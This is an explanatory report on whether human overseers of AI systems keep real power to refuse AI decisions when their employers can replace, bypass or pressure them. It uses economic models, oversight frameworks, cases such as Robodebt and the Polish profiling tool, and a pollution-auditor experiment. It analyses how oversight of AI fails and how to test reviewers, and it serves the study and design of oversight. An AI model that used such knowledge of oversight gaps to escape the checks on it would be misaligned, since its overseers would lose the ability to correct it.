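# Replaceable human overseers: do people who must approve AI decisions keep the power to refuse?

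## What is a human veto over an AI system, and how can it be lost?

Human oversight of AI means putting a person in a position to monitor an automated system and to correct or stop it. Welfare offices, hospitals, police forces and AI companies use it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk. The overseer may be a case worker, a radiologist, a content moderator or a safety reviewer. An organisation nearly always appoints and pays the overseer and could replace them, so whether they can really refuse to approve a decision depends partly on the organisation.

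Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling tool that sorted unemployed people into three categories. The tool scored the information staff entered while interviewing each jobseeker. According to GISWatch, a report series on digital rights, the resulting profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. A client adviser could override the profile. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

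Suppose one adviser in such an office overrides more profiles than the manager likes. The manager could move the adviser to other work and give the job to a colleague who is more likely to approve, which is replacement by a person. The office could instead buy software that compares each profile with the file and signs it off, which is replacement by an automated check. Or the manager could let the adviser keep the job and title but forbid overrides or send disputed files to someone else. This is bypass, and it is what the managers who banned overrides did.

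A human veto can be bypassed without anyone giving an order. When software selects which outputs a person sees, its settings limit what that person can refuse. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, uses a small experiment on routing to argue that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on how competent they are. The experiment did not observe reviewers at work, so it shows how a gap in oversight can arise but not how much harm follows.

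### Authority on paper and in practice

An overseer is a person whose job is to approve, review, override or stop what an automated system does, or what the team running it does. A veto is the power to keep a decision from taking effect, not just to comment on it. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

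In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The Polish advisers had formal authority over every profile, but no real authority where a manager banned overrides. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on large language models, draws a similar contrast between ceremonial sign-off and substantive review. It adds that effective oversight depends in part on the institution's willingness to accept the burden of an override. An organisation that can get approval elsewhere has little reason to accept that burden. Replaceability means how easily and cheaply the organisation can get the approval it needs without a particular overseer.

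### Where approvals sit in an AI pipeline

An AI pipeline is the chain of steps by which people build, release and use a system, from labelling data to acting on outputs. In the pipeline for a tool that flags bleeding on head scans, a reviewer can reject a batch of badly labelled scans before training. A technical lead can refuse to start a training run, or halt one. Someone at the manufacturer signs the release. At the hospital, a committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and a radiologist accepts or overrides the finding on each scan. A clinical lead can suspend the tool altogether. If a patient contests a diagnosis, another doctor can review the case.

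All but the last of the hospital roles come from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The seminar's own report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), lists approval of outputs, monitoring, correction, the stop button and re-examination after a complaint. It covers labelling and the decision to release only briefly, because the participants treat oversight as something that typically happens while a system is running.

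That leaves out some of the approvals where refusal is most disruptive. Overriding one profile takes an adviser's office a few minutes, but a reviewer who refuses to approve a release can hold up a whole product. The more disruptive the refusal, the stronger the incentive to find someone else who will sign.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and identify four conditions an overseer must meet to do that. Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk. Self-control means being able to decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which a severely sleep-deprived person may not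 manage. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the other interests involved.

Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and the desire to do the job properly, each to the degree that the setting demands. On their account, the first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. They wrote with run-time oversight in mind, but they note that the definition fits many other roles along the pipeline.

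Bypass undermines the human's causal power. The paper's term for what remains is a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where the human's actions are ignored by default. Replacement by an automated check goes further and leaves no human with causal power at that step. Losing the choice may also change how people see their position. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. These are self-reported feelings, so they do not show that the first group actually knew less.

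The threat of being replaced by another person is harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options, such as halting an entire production line for no reason. By that test, an adviser who expects to lose their post for overriding the AI still has causal power, because the override works. The threat instead damages the adviser's intentions by giving them a private interest in approving. Pandering means choosing what the person who controls one's job wants instead of what one judges right.

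The EDPS version of the four conditions has "agency" where Sterz and colleagues have self-control, and EDPS says operators can exercise agency only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system. The difference matters for assigning blame. Under the Sterz definitions, a frightened adviser who knowingly approves a wrong profile remains morally responsible for it, while on the EDPS reading, the employer never gave that adviser the agency the role required.

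The Sterz scheme is better for diagnosis because it distinguishes a button that doesn't work from one that people are afraid to press. But it needs to specify the period over which causal power is judged. If a manager can have a colleague approve the same file the next morning, the adviser's refusal only delays the decision, so the adviser has causal power over an afternoon but not over a week. The threat of replacement therefore affects an overseer's fitting intentions, and carrying it out affects their causal power. The overseer can keep epistemic access and self-control in both cases.

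An employer can change what overseers intend to do without threatening to dismiss anyone. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments. Staff formally had to validate the debt notices. The EDPS attributes their failure to do so largely to policies and performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over accuracy.

The Dagstuhl framework builds on the four conditions and rearranges them. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Intervention requires capability, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and feasibility, which includes the effort of intervening, its economic cost and any damage to reputation. Listing these burdens openly is an improvement because it accounts for an override that exists and works but is too burdensome to use. The framework also separates real-time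 oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of the system's behaviour over time and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. This separation helps in spotting bypass. For example, a radiologist can keep full authority over each scan while people in the systemic layer decide what the tool flags.

The framework's template for documenting oversight has entries for what an overseer may decide and which bodies allocate oversight responsibilities, but none for who can take those responsibilities away or on what grounds. In the worked example on hiring, the manager who must check the AI's scores is also responsible for completing the task quickly and reports to a group leader. The completed form does not record what happens if careful checking slows the hiring down. The air traffic control example comes closest to addressing these omissions, with its "clear separation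 between compliance and operational roles".

### Other reasons for rubber-stamping

Reviewers also approve wrong outputs for reasons unrelated to job security. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, including among experienced radiologists. Fear of losing their jobs is unlikely to explain this in such a study. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is most likely with systems that perform well, because it is then rational for reviewers to direct their attention elsewhere.

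Overload produces the same behaviour. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, argues that review becomes nominal once there is persistently more material than can be checked. In a workshop run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) and reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating.

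Overseers can also lose their veto when they lack information or the training needed to use it. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers received risk scores for partner violence that they often did not know how to interpret, and according to the EDPS, they sometimes followed the scores uncritically.

In real workplaces, these causes occur together. The Polish advisers had managers who banned overrides, but also heavy workloads, little training, unclear guidelines and outputs that were hard to assess. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same tool, sorts the influences on advisers into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A low number of overrides in such an office would not show which of these influences was responsible.

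### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The usual statistic on human review is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change or reject. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure could reflect rubber-stamping, or it could reflect good reviewing of a tool that is right 95% of the time.

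A little algebra shows the problem. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake. The override rate is then

*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides only those 50, so *r* is 5%. A reviewer who overrides one case in twenty at random also has a rate of 5%, but catches two or three errors on average and wrongly overrides about 47 correct decisions. A rate of 1% could come from a reviewer who misses 40 of the 50 errors, or from a perfect reviewer of a better system that errs once in a hundred cases.

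A high correction rate proves no more than a low one. Sterz and colleagues mention that overseers might override outputs to feel needed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with case reviews, the time spent on each review and the reviewer's freedom to decide.

Measuring *c* is therefore the first job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, proposes planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. Airport security does this already, by projecting fictional threats into X-ray images. The paper would also compare the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and review time with the time available. But a low catch rate still leaves the cause open, and each cause predicts something different:

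| Why a wrong output gets through | What a test should find | What should raise the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer judges correctly alone, then follows the machine | Recording a judgement before the output appears |
| Overload | Errors slip through when the queue is long | Fewer cases, or more time for each |
| Lack of information | The reviewer misses the error even with time to spare | Better evidence and training |
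| Replaceability | The reviewer sees the error and approves anyway | Removing the penalty for refusing, with all else unchanged |

Tests with planted faults can miss a reviewer who is afraid to reject real outputs, because rejecting a planted fault has no consequences for the organisation. A sign of this fear is that the reviewer catches most planted faults but overrides real outputs far less often than the machine's error rate warrants. The same pattern could appear if the planted faults were easier to spot, so this possibility has to be checked.

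Written reasons can help if the employer asks for them for both approvals and overrides. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report only when they override may approve to avoid having to justify themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes requiring reasons in both cases and auditing a sample of the approvals.

A reviewer who sees an error may stay silent for reasons other than fear. In experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Some of that may be loyalty. To show that replaceability affects reviewers' decisions, a study would have to find that those decisions change when the consequences of refusing change, while the system, the workload and the information stay the same.

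Outside the laboratory, few employers record what reviewers privately thought. The next best evidence is what happened to the people who refused, whether the decisions they blocked went through by another route, and whether approvals rose after someone new gained control over the reviewers' jobs. Such a rise can also be a selection effect, a change in a group's decisions caused by who stays in it. If frequent refusers leave and everyone else decides as before, the group's override rate falls. Distinguishing this from pandering requires records on individual reviewers, including those who left.

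## Why would being replaceable weaken a veto?

Economists have long studied people who decide on someone else's behalf and can lose the right to do so. Their models suggest that an employer who can replace an overseer depends less on what that overseer knows and loses less by breaking a promise to respect the veto. The employer can also make the overseer's job depend on approving the AI's decisions. The main models concern managers, subordinates and politicians, so they need some adaptation to apply to people who review AI systems. The worked examples use invented numbers.

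### Power from knowing more

Aghion and Tirole explain how someone without the formal right to decide can end up deciding. Their model has a principal, who holds the right to choose among several projects, and an agent, who investigates the projects and recommends one. In a bank, the principal could be the head of lending and the agent a reviewer who checks an AI system's loan decisions. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that both would rather do nothing than pick one at random.

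Let *E* be the probability that the principal finds out what each project is worth, and let *e* now be the probability that the agent does. A principal who finds out chooses their own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. A principal who does not find out accepts the recommendation, because overruling it would mean guessing. The agent therefore gets their way with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*

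which measures the agent's real authority. The principal's payoff is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − the cost of finding out

Here *B* is the profit from the principal's favourite project, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of *B* the principal can expect from the agent's favourite. If *α* is close to 1, the two want nearly the same things, and the principal loses little by deferring to the agent.

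The agent's effort to investigate is wasted whenever the principal finds out independently. So the agent keeps investigating only until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − *E*) × *b*, where *E* is the probability that the principal finds out independently and *b* is what the agent gains from getting their preferred project. The agent therefore investigates less when the principal is more likely to be informed.

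Replaceability raises *E*, because an employer who can ask another reviewer or run another check no longer depends on this one. Suppose the bank reviewer's disutility from effort is *e*²/2 and *b* is 0.75, so that the reviewer chooses *e* = 0.75 × (1 − *E*). If the head of lending finds out the truth in 20% of cases, the reviewer finds it out in 60% and gets their way in 48%. Then the bank buys a second system that investigates the same files, and *E* rises to 80%. Nobody threatens the reviewer or changes their job description, but their own success rate drops to 15% and their real authority falls from 48% to 3%. With the old level of effort it would have fallen only to 12%, so part of the loss comes from the reviewer making less effort.

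*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model by giving the principal an AI system that finds the best project with probability *E* at no extra cost. In this version, a human with the right to decide works harder than one who only advises. If the AI system has that right, the human is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

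This can leave the employer worse off. In Athey and colleagues' simplest case, the human wants exactly what the employer wants. Without an AI system, the human investigates fully and the employer earns *B*. If the employer hands the decision to a system that succeeds half the time, the human's effort falls by half. The employer then earns half of *B* from the system's successes and a quarter of *B* from the human's, or 0.75 × *B*. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sensibly choose a less reliable system to keep the human working. But they also find that the AI system should always have the decision if *E* is at least as large as *α*. For example, an employer who expects only 60% of the possible profit from the human's favourite project should give the decision to a system that succeeds 60% of the time.

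Closer checking does not always discourage effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with others in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, and more checking makes the agent behave better. An employer will probably get more careful reviews by checking whether reviewers opened the file before signing, but may get less careful ones by redoing every judgement.

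Managers who supervise many people have less time to find things out, which leaves their subordinates with more real authority. Urgency has the same effect. But the overseer of an AI system is also in the manager's position, because the overseer accepts or refuses what the system proposes. Time pressure that stops a manager from second-guessing the overseer can also stop the overseer from second-guessing the system. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies this theory to AI decision support, notes that managers can keep the formal sign-off and still lose real authority to a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs.

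In a laboratory game described in *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), the person in charge could keep a decision or delegate it. People often kept it when delegating would have earned them more, and a large share of subordinates made too little effort even though more effort would have paid better. Real employers may therefore hold on to control, and real overseers may give up, more readily than money alone would explain.

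### A veto on loan

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can sign a contract that permanently hands over the right to decide. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that this is possible inside a firm. A boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so subordinates' decision rights are "loaned, not owned". A manager who tells a safety reviewer that the reviewer has the final say is making a promise, and will keep it only as long as breaking it would be worse for the manager than keeping it.

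The condition for keeping the promise can be adapted to an overseer's veto as follows. Let *C* be the cost to the firm of honouring one particular veto. Let *V* be the yearly gain from an overseer who trusts the promise, compared with the best the firm could do without one. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which the firm discounts future money. If the firm overrules the veto, it saves *C* today, but the overseer stops trusting it and the firm loses *V* every year from then on. The present value of that loss is

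*V*/(1 + *r*) + *V*/(1 + *r*)² + *V*/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *V*/*r*

The firm honours the veto only if *C* is less than *V*/*r*.

Suppose a trusted overseer is worth 2 million a year to a company that discounts at 10%. The company will honour vetoes that cost it up to 20 million, which is 2 million divided by 0.1. Then it buys software that catches most of the same problems, so the overseer's extra contribution shrinks to 0.5 million a year and the limit falls to 5 million. Before the purchase, the company would have honoured a veto that cost it 12 million by delaying a product. Now it will override that veto, even though the overseer's skill and contract haven't changed.

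A ready supply of new reviewers also lowers the limit, because the company's losses end sooner. If the company can hire someone and win their trust within two years, overruling the old reviewer costs it only two years of gains. At 2 million a year, that is 2/1.1 + 2/1.1², or about 3.5 million, compared with 20 million if the trust never comes back. This assumes that the new reviewer does not hold the predecessor's treatment against the company. If new reviewers hear about it and do, the loss lasts longer and the veto is safer.

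In both cases, the vetoes that would cost the company the most lose their protection first. A reviewer could keep blocking individual loans every week, maintain an override rate that looks healthy, and learn that the veto no longer holds only when trying to stop a product launch. A company's record of respecting small refusals is therefore weak evidence that it would respect a large one.

The same three economists had found a similar effect in promises about pay. Firms often promise to reward work that only a supervisor's judgement can measure. According to *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), firms cannot sustain such promises once objective measures are nearly perfect, because they could break their word and still manage well enough. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which better objective measures make the relationship more valuable and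 give the firm more reason to keep its word. Software could likewise make the relationship with an overseer more valuable. If a system sorts the routine cases well enough for the overseer to spend the day on hard ones, *V* might rise from 2 million to 3 million and the limit from 20 million to 30 million.

The effect on the veto therefore depends on whether the software replaces the overseer's judgement or makes it more useful. The formula also leaves out other possible deterrents to overruling the overseer, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a scandal.

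### The price of a refusal

An overseer who fears for their job may never use the veto, even if the employer would have honoured it. Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask when officials act on their own judgement and when they do what is popular. They compare politicians, whom voters can remove, with judges, whom voters cannot. They model elections partly to avoid modelling what a supervisor wants and believes, so applying their result to employers requires further adaptation.

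In the model, an official chooses between a popular action and an unpopular one in each of two periods. The official knows which is right, while voters only think the popular one is more likely to be. For an overseer, approving is the popular action, refusing is the unpopular one, and the employer takes the place of the voters.

*G* is the satisfaction the overseer gets from making the choice they prefer. *R* is the value of holding the post, including its pay and prestige. *β* is the weight the overseer gives to the next period compared with this one. From these, Maskin and Tirole define

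*δ* = *β* × (*G* + *R*)/*G*

which is the value of still having the job next period, relative to the value of acting on one's preference today.

Now suppose the overseer would keep the job with probability *x*ₐ after approving and *x*ᵣ after refusing. An overseer who thinks the output is wrong and refuses it gets *G* today. One who approves it gives up *G* but improves their chance of being there next period, which is worth *β* × (*G* + *R*) to them. Approving is the better deal if

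*β* × (*G* + *R*) × (*x*ₐ − *x*ᵣ) > *G*

and dividing both sides by *G* gives

*δ* × (*x*ₐ − *x*ᵣ) > 1

With *β* = 0.9, *G* = 1 and *R* = 2, *δ* is 2.7, so the overseer panders, approving against their own judgement, when approving raises their chance of keeping the job by more than 1/2.7, or about 37 percentage points, compared with refusing. If 95% of those who approve keep their jobs and 55% of those who refuse do, the gap is 40 points and the overseer panders. If 65% of those who refuse keep their jobs, the gap is 30 points and the overseer refuses.

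In this model, the pressure to pander depends on how much overseers think a refusal would reduce their chances of keeping the job, not on how secure the job is overall. An overseer whose short contract will end whatever they decide can refuse without hurting those chances. Someone in a fairly safe job may still pander if the few dismissals all follow refusals. A survey that asked reviewers only how secure they felt would miss this difference.

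The overseer's choice also depends on how important the case is. Maskin and Tirole consider a decision, such as whether to go to war, on which following one's own judgment is worth much more than usual. If today's decision is worth 3 to the overseer and a typical future one is still worth 1, *δ* for today's decision is 0.9 × (1 + 2)/3, or 0.9. The overseer would then refuse even if dismissal were certain. So the model predicts that overseers will pander on middling cases and resist on grave ones. But refusals in grave cases are often the expensive ones that an employer is most tempted to overrule.

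Employers can cause pandering even when they sincerely try to reward good work. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluations. In the example from the blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss has a rough estimate of some number and wants an employee to find a better one. If nobody ever learns the true figure, the boss can judge the employee's answer only by how close it is to the boss's own estimate, so the employee benefits from shading it in that direction. Prendergast finds that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest. A person who reviews AI decisions is in much the same position when their manager already believes the system is accurate, particularly if mistakes take years to come to light.

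### Less reason to investigate

Maskin and Tirole next suppose that finding out the right answer costs the official *c*. Let *p* be the probability that the popular action is right. A judge with a secure post could save the effort, choose the popular action and be right with probability *p*. Investigating helps only in the remaining cases, so the judge investigates if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *c*

A politician has less to gain. If the investigation shows that the unpopular action is right, the politician must either ignore the finding or risk losing office by acting on it. Extending this to an overseer for whom refusal makes dismissal more likely but not certain, and leaving aside the cost of investigating again next period, the condition becomes

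(1 − *p*) × *G* × (1 − *δ* × gap) > *c*

where the gap is *x*ₐ − *x*ᵣ.

Suppose approving is right 80% of the time and *G* is 1. A secure overseer will investigate if the cost is below 0.2. An overseer with a *δ* of 2.7 and a gap of 20 points will investigate only if the cost is below 0.2 × (1 − 0.54), or about 0.09. This second overseer does not pander, because 0.54 is less than 1. They would refuse if they found an error, but they are less likely to look for one. If an employer interviewed such overseers, they would truthfully say that they had never approved anything they knew to be wrong.

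Better AI systems weaken the incentive for everyone. If approving is right 98% of the time, even the secure overseer's limit is only 0.02. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study this problem for reviewers whose pay depends on accuracy. When the system is rarely wrong, a reviewer can accept every output and still score well. With a fixed reward for each correct answer, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the system's error rate. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, the payment must rise at least fiftyfold. They prove that no payment rule based only on observed accuracy avoids the problem, although a more elaborate rule might need smaller increases.

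The proposed solution is to pay reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. In the simplest example, a reviewer's effort equals the share of planted cases multiplied by the value of the bonus to the reviewer, regardless of the system's own error rate. Nobody in this model risks dismissal, so inattention can grow as systems improve even if reviewers' jobs are safe, and protecting those jobs would not fix it.

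Job security does matter for slower kinds of learning. An overseer can take months to discover how a particular system fails, and that knowledge may be worth little to another employer. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models civil servants deciding whether to invest in expertise. "Zealots" care about policy, while "slackers" care only about material rewards. Zealots invest only if they expect to stay long enough to use their expertise and the legislature gives them room to act on it. By this reasoning, an overseer with a job for life but no real veto would have little reason to study the system, and so would one with a veto who expects to leave next month.

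In Gailmard and Patty's model, slackers never become experts, so a legislature that wants expertise gets it from people who will bend policy towards their own views. An employer who gives overseers secure posts and strong vetoes should expect the expert ones to bend decisions in the same way.

### Who stays and who leaves

Dismissals can also make a team more lenient through the selection effect. In a hypothetical large team, half the reviewers are strict and veto 10% of cases, while the other half are lenient and veto 2%. Each reviewer handles the same number of similar cases. Every year the employer dismisses 40% of the strict reviewers and 10% of the lenient ones, and half of the replacements are strict.

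Let *s* be the share of strict reviewers this year. Next year's share is made up of the strict reviewers who stay and the strict half of the recruits:

next year's share = 0.6 × *s* + 0.5 × [0.4 × *s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*)] = 0.75 × *s* + 0.05

The share of strict reviewers falls from 50% to 42.5% after one year and to about 33% after three, and it settles at 20%. A team of 100 then has 20 strict reviewers and 80 lenient ones. Each year the employer dismisses eight of each and hires eight of each, so the mix stays the same. The team's average veto rate has fallen from 6% to 3.6%, even though no reviewer has changed their mind about any case.

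Hiring can add to the effect. If only a quarter of recruits are strict, the strict share settles at about 8% and the veto rate at about 2.6%. The employer need not intend this. Strict reviewers may well be slower, since writing up a refusal takes time, and if so, a manager who fires reviewers for slow work would produce the same drift.

Reform should reverse the effects of pandering faster than those of selection. Overseers who pander should start refusing again soon after the employer removes the penalty, if they believe the change is real. A team reshaped by dismissals recovers only as people leave and are replaced. If the employer in the example began losing 10% of both kinds of reviewer each year, the strict share would take almost seven years to rise from 20% to 35%, halfway back to 50%.

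The arithmetic doesn't show whether the strict reviewers were right. If the AI system is wrong in 10% of cases and the strict reviewers veto exactly those, the employer is driving out its best reviewers. But if the system is wrong in 2% of cases and the lenient reviewers catch all of those errors, at least four in five of the strict reviewers' vetoes are mistakes, and the employer is improving the team.

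### When removability helps

Maskin and Tirole's model also contains a case for making officials removable. Some officials in it are "noncongruent", meaning they want the opposite of what serves the voters. The workplace equivalent is a bad overseer who, unlike a good one, prefers whichever decision is wrong for the employer. If that overseer can't be removed, they do damage in both of the model's periods.

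Suppose first that the employer must decide whom to keep before learning whether a decision was right. If *δ* is below 1, the wish to stay in office is weak, so overseers do what they prefer, and their choices are evidence of whether they are good. If 80% of overseers are good and approving is right 70% of the time, good overseers approve in 70% of cases and bad ones in 30%. An overseer who approves is then good with a probability of about 90%, and one who refuses with a probability of 63%. A new recruit has an 80% chance of being good. The employer therefore gains by keeping those who approve and replacing those who refuse, even though most of the people it replaces are good overseers who refused correctly.

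If *δ* is above 1, this screening breaks down because good and bad overseers both approve in order to stay. But feedback can restore some of the benefit. Let *q* be the probability that the employer learns whether the first decision was right before choosing whom to keep. A bad overseer who makes the right decision gives up *G* but avoids a probability *q* of being found out, so they are better off behaving well if *δ* × *q* is greater than 1. With a *δ* of 2.7, that requires *q* to be above 37%. All overseers can keep approving everything only if *δ* × (1 − 2*q*) is greater than 1, which requires *q* to be below about 31%. Between those two values, bad overseers behave well some of the time.

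With the same 80% and 70%, the expected number of right decisions over the two periods is:

| Arrangement | Right decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| No overseer, and the employer always approves | 1.40 |
| Removable overseer, *δ* above 1, no feedback | 1.50 |
| Secure overseer | 1.60 |
| Removable overseer, *δ* below 1, no feedback | 1.66 |
| Removable overseer, *δ* above 1, fast feedback | 1.80 |

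The value of a secure job depends heavily on how quickly people find out whether a reviewer's decision was right. A reviewer of fraud alerts may learn within weeks which transactions were genuine, but nobody may ever find out that a rejected job applicant would have done well.

Maskin and Tirole also assume that feedback is equally likely after either action, which is doubtful for vetoes. If an overseer approves a faulty system, the fault may show up in use, but if the overseer blocks it, the harm never happens and nothing proves the overseer right. If feedback arrives only after approvals, everyone goes on approving as long as *δ* × (1 − *q*) > 1, which in the example holds until *q* reaches 63%, twice the earlier figure. An employer who wants the benefits of removability would need a way to assess refusals, such as testing the blocked system where it cannot hurt anyone. Maskin and Tirole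 suggest that independent evaluators can improve feedback, and they tentatively add that the evaluators should not be removable either, because they might pander too.

*Fire At Will* (Alexander and Holloway, 2026) studies a case closer to ordinary employment, comparing two rules for dismissing American civil servants. Under at-will employment, an administration can fire anyone for any reason, while under just-cause employment it needs verifiable evidence of shirking. Officials who share the administration's politics work harder when they could be dismissed after a failed project than when they are formally monitored under the just-cause rule. But officials from the other party have no reason to make an effort if they expect to lose their jobs whatever the result. The more of these officials an administration has to work with, the better the just-cause rule performs relative to at-will employment.

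Job protection also affects who applies. In the formal model of *Civil service reform, self‐selection, and bureaucratic performance*, stronger protection makes government careers more attractive to motivated people, because they don't have to work as hard to set themselves apart from unmotivated colleagues. It also makes unmotivated people harder to remove, so performance can rise or fall as protection increases.

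Whether AI overseers should be replaceable depends largely on whose interests they are there to protect. So far, a "right" decision has meant one that is right for the employer. Maskin and Tirole extend their model to a majority that knows what it wants and a minority that may bear the cost. In the model, officials whom the majority can remove give the minority too little weight, so officials it cannot remove are better if the likely harm to the minority is large enough. A bank loses its own money on bad loans, so it has good reason to remove a reviewer who keeps missing them. If a welfare office wrongly cuts off a benefit, the claimant bears most of the loss but has no say in whether the reviewer keeps the job.

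## Do reviewers decide differently when their job depends on the answer?

The best experimental evidence comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed who chose and paid the auditors, then compared their readings with independent measurements. The auditors had to decide whether to report results that the people paying them did not want, although they had no veto and no AI system to review.

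### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the normal rules, the factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. An audit firm may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw the certificate of an auditor who files inaccurate reports.

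The regulator thought the audit reports too unreliable to use. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often did not take all the required measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The 240 control plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. For the 233 treatment plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees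 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced visits, called back-checks, to a sample of control plants. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with the colleges' readings, taken at the same place soon afterwards. The clearest case is suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in chimney gases. Auditors reported that 7% of control plants were over the legal limit, but the back-checks showed that 59% were. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

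| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings reported as within the limit, compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The main result, in the last row, is that the reform cut false reports of compliance by 81% across all pollutants. Auditors at plants in the treatment group still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

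The treatment plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visit, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Extreme readings at a few control plants account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

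Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Accurate audits probably changed behaviour mainly at the dirtiest plants because those plants had more reason to fear the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

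### The same firms gave different answers

Some audit firms worked for both kinds of plant at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, which helps test whether reports became more honest only because the scheme attracted more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the treatment group, against 15 points across all firms. The same firms evidently could produce less flattering reports, and did so more often when the plant was not the customer.

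But the comparison follows firms, and a firm with several audit teams might have sent its more careful people to the plants where back-checks were likely. A stricter version of the test subtracts the back-check result from the auditor's own reading, to allow for real differences in pollution. It uses far fewer readings, and the within-firm estimate is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12).

### Why the experiment cannot isolate replaceability

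In the treatment group, the researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid and how much, whether anyone checked the readings, and eventually whether accuracy earned a bonus. The sample was too small to test each of these four changes separately.

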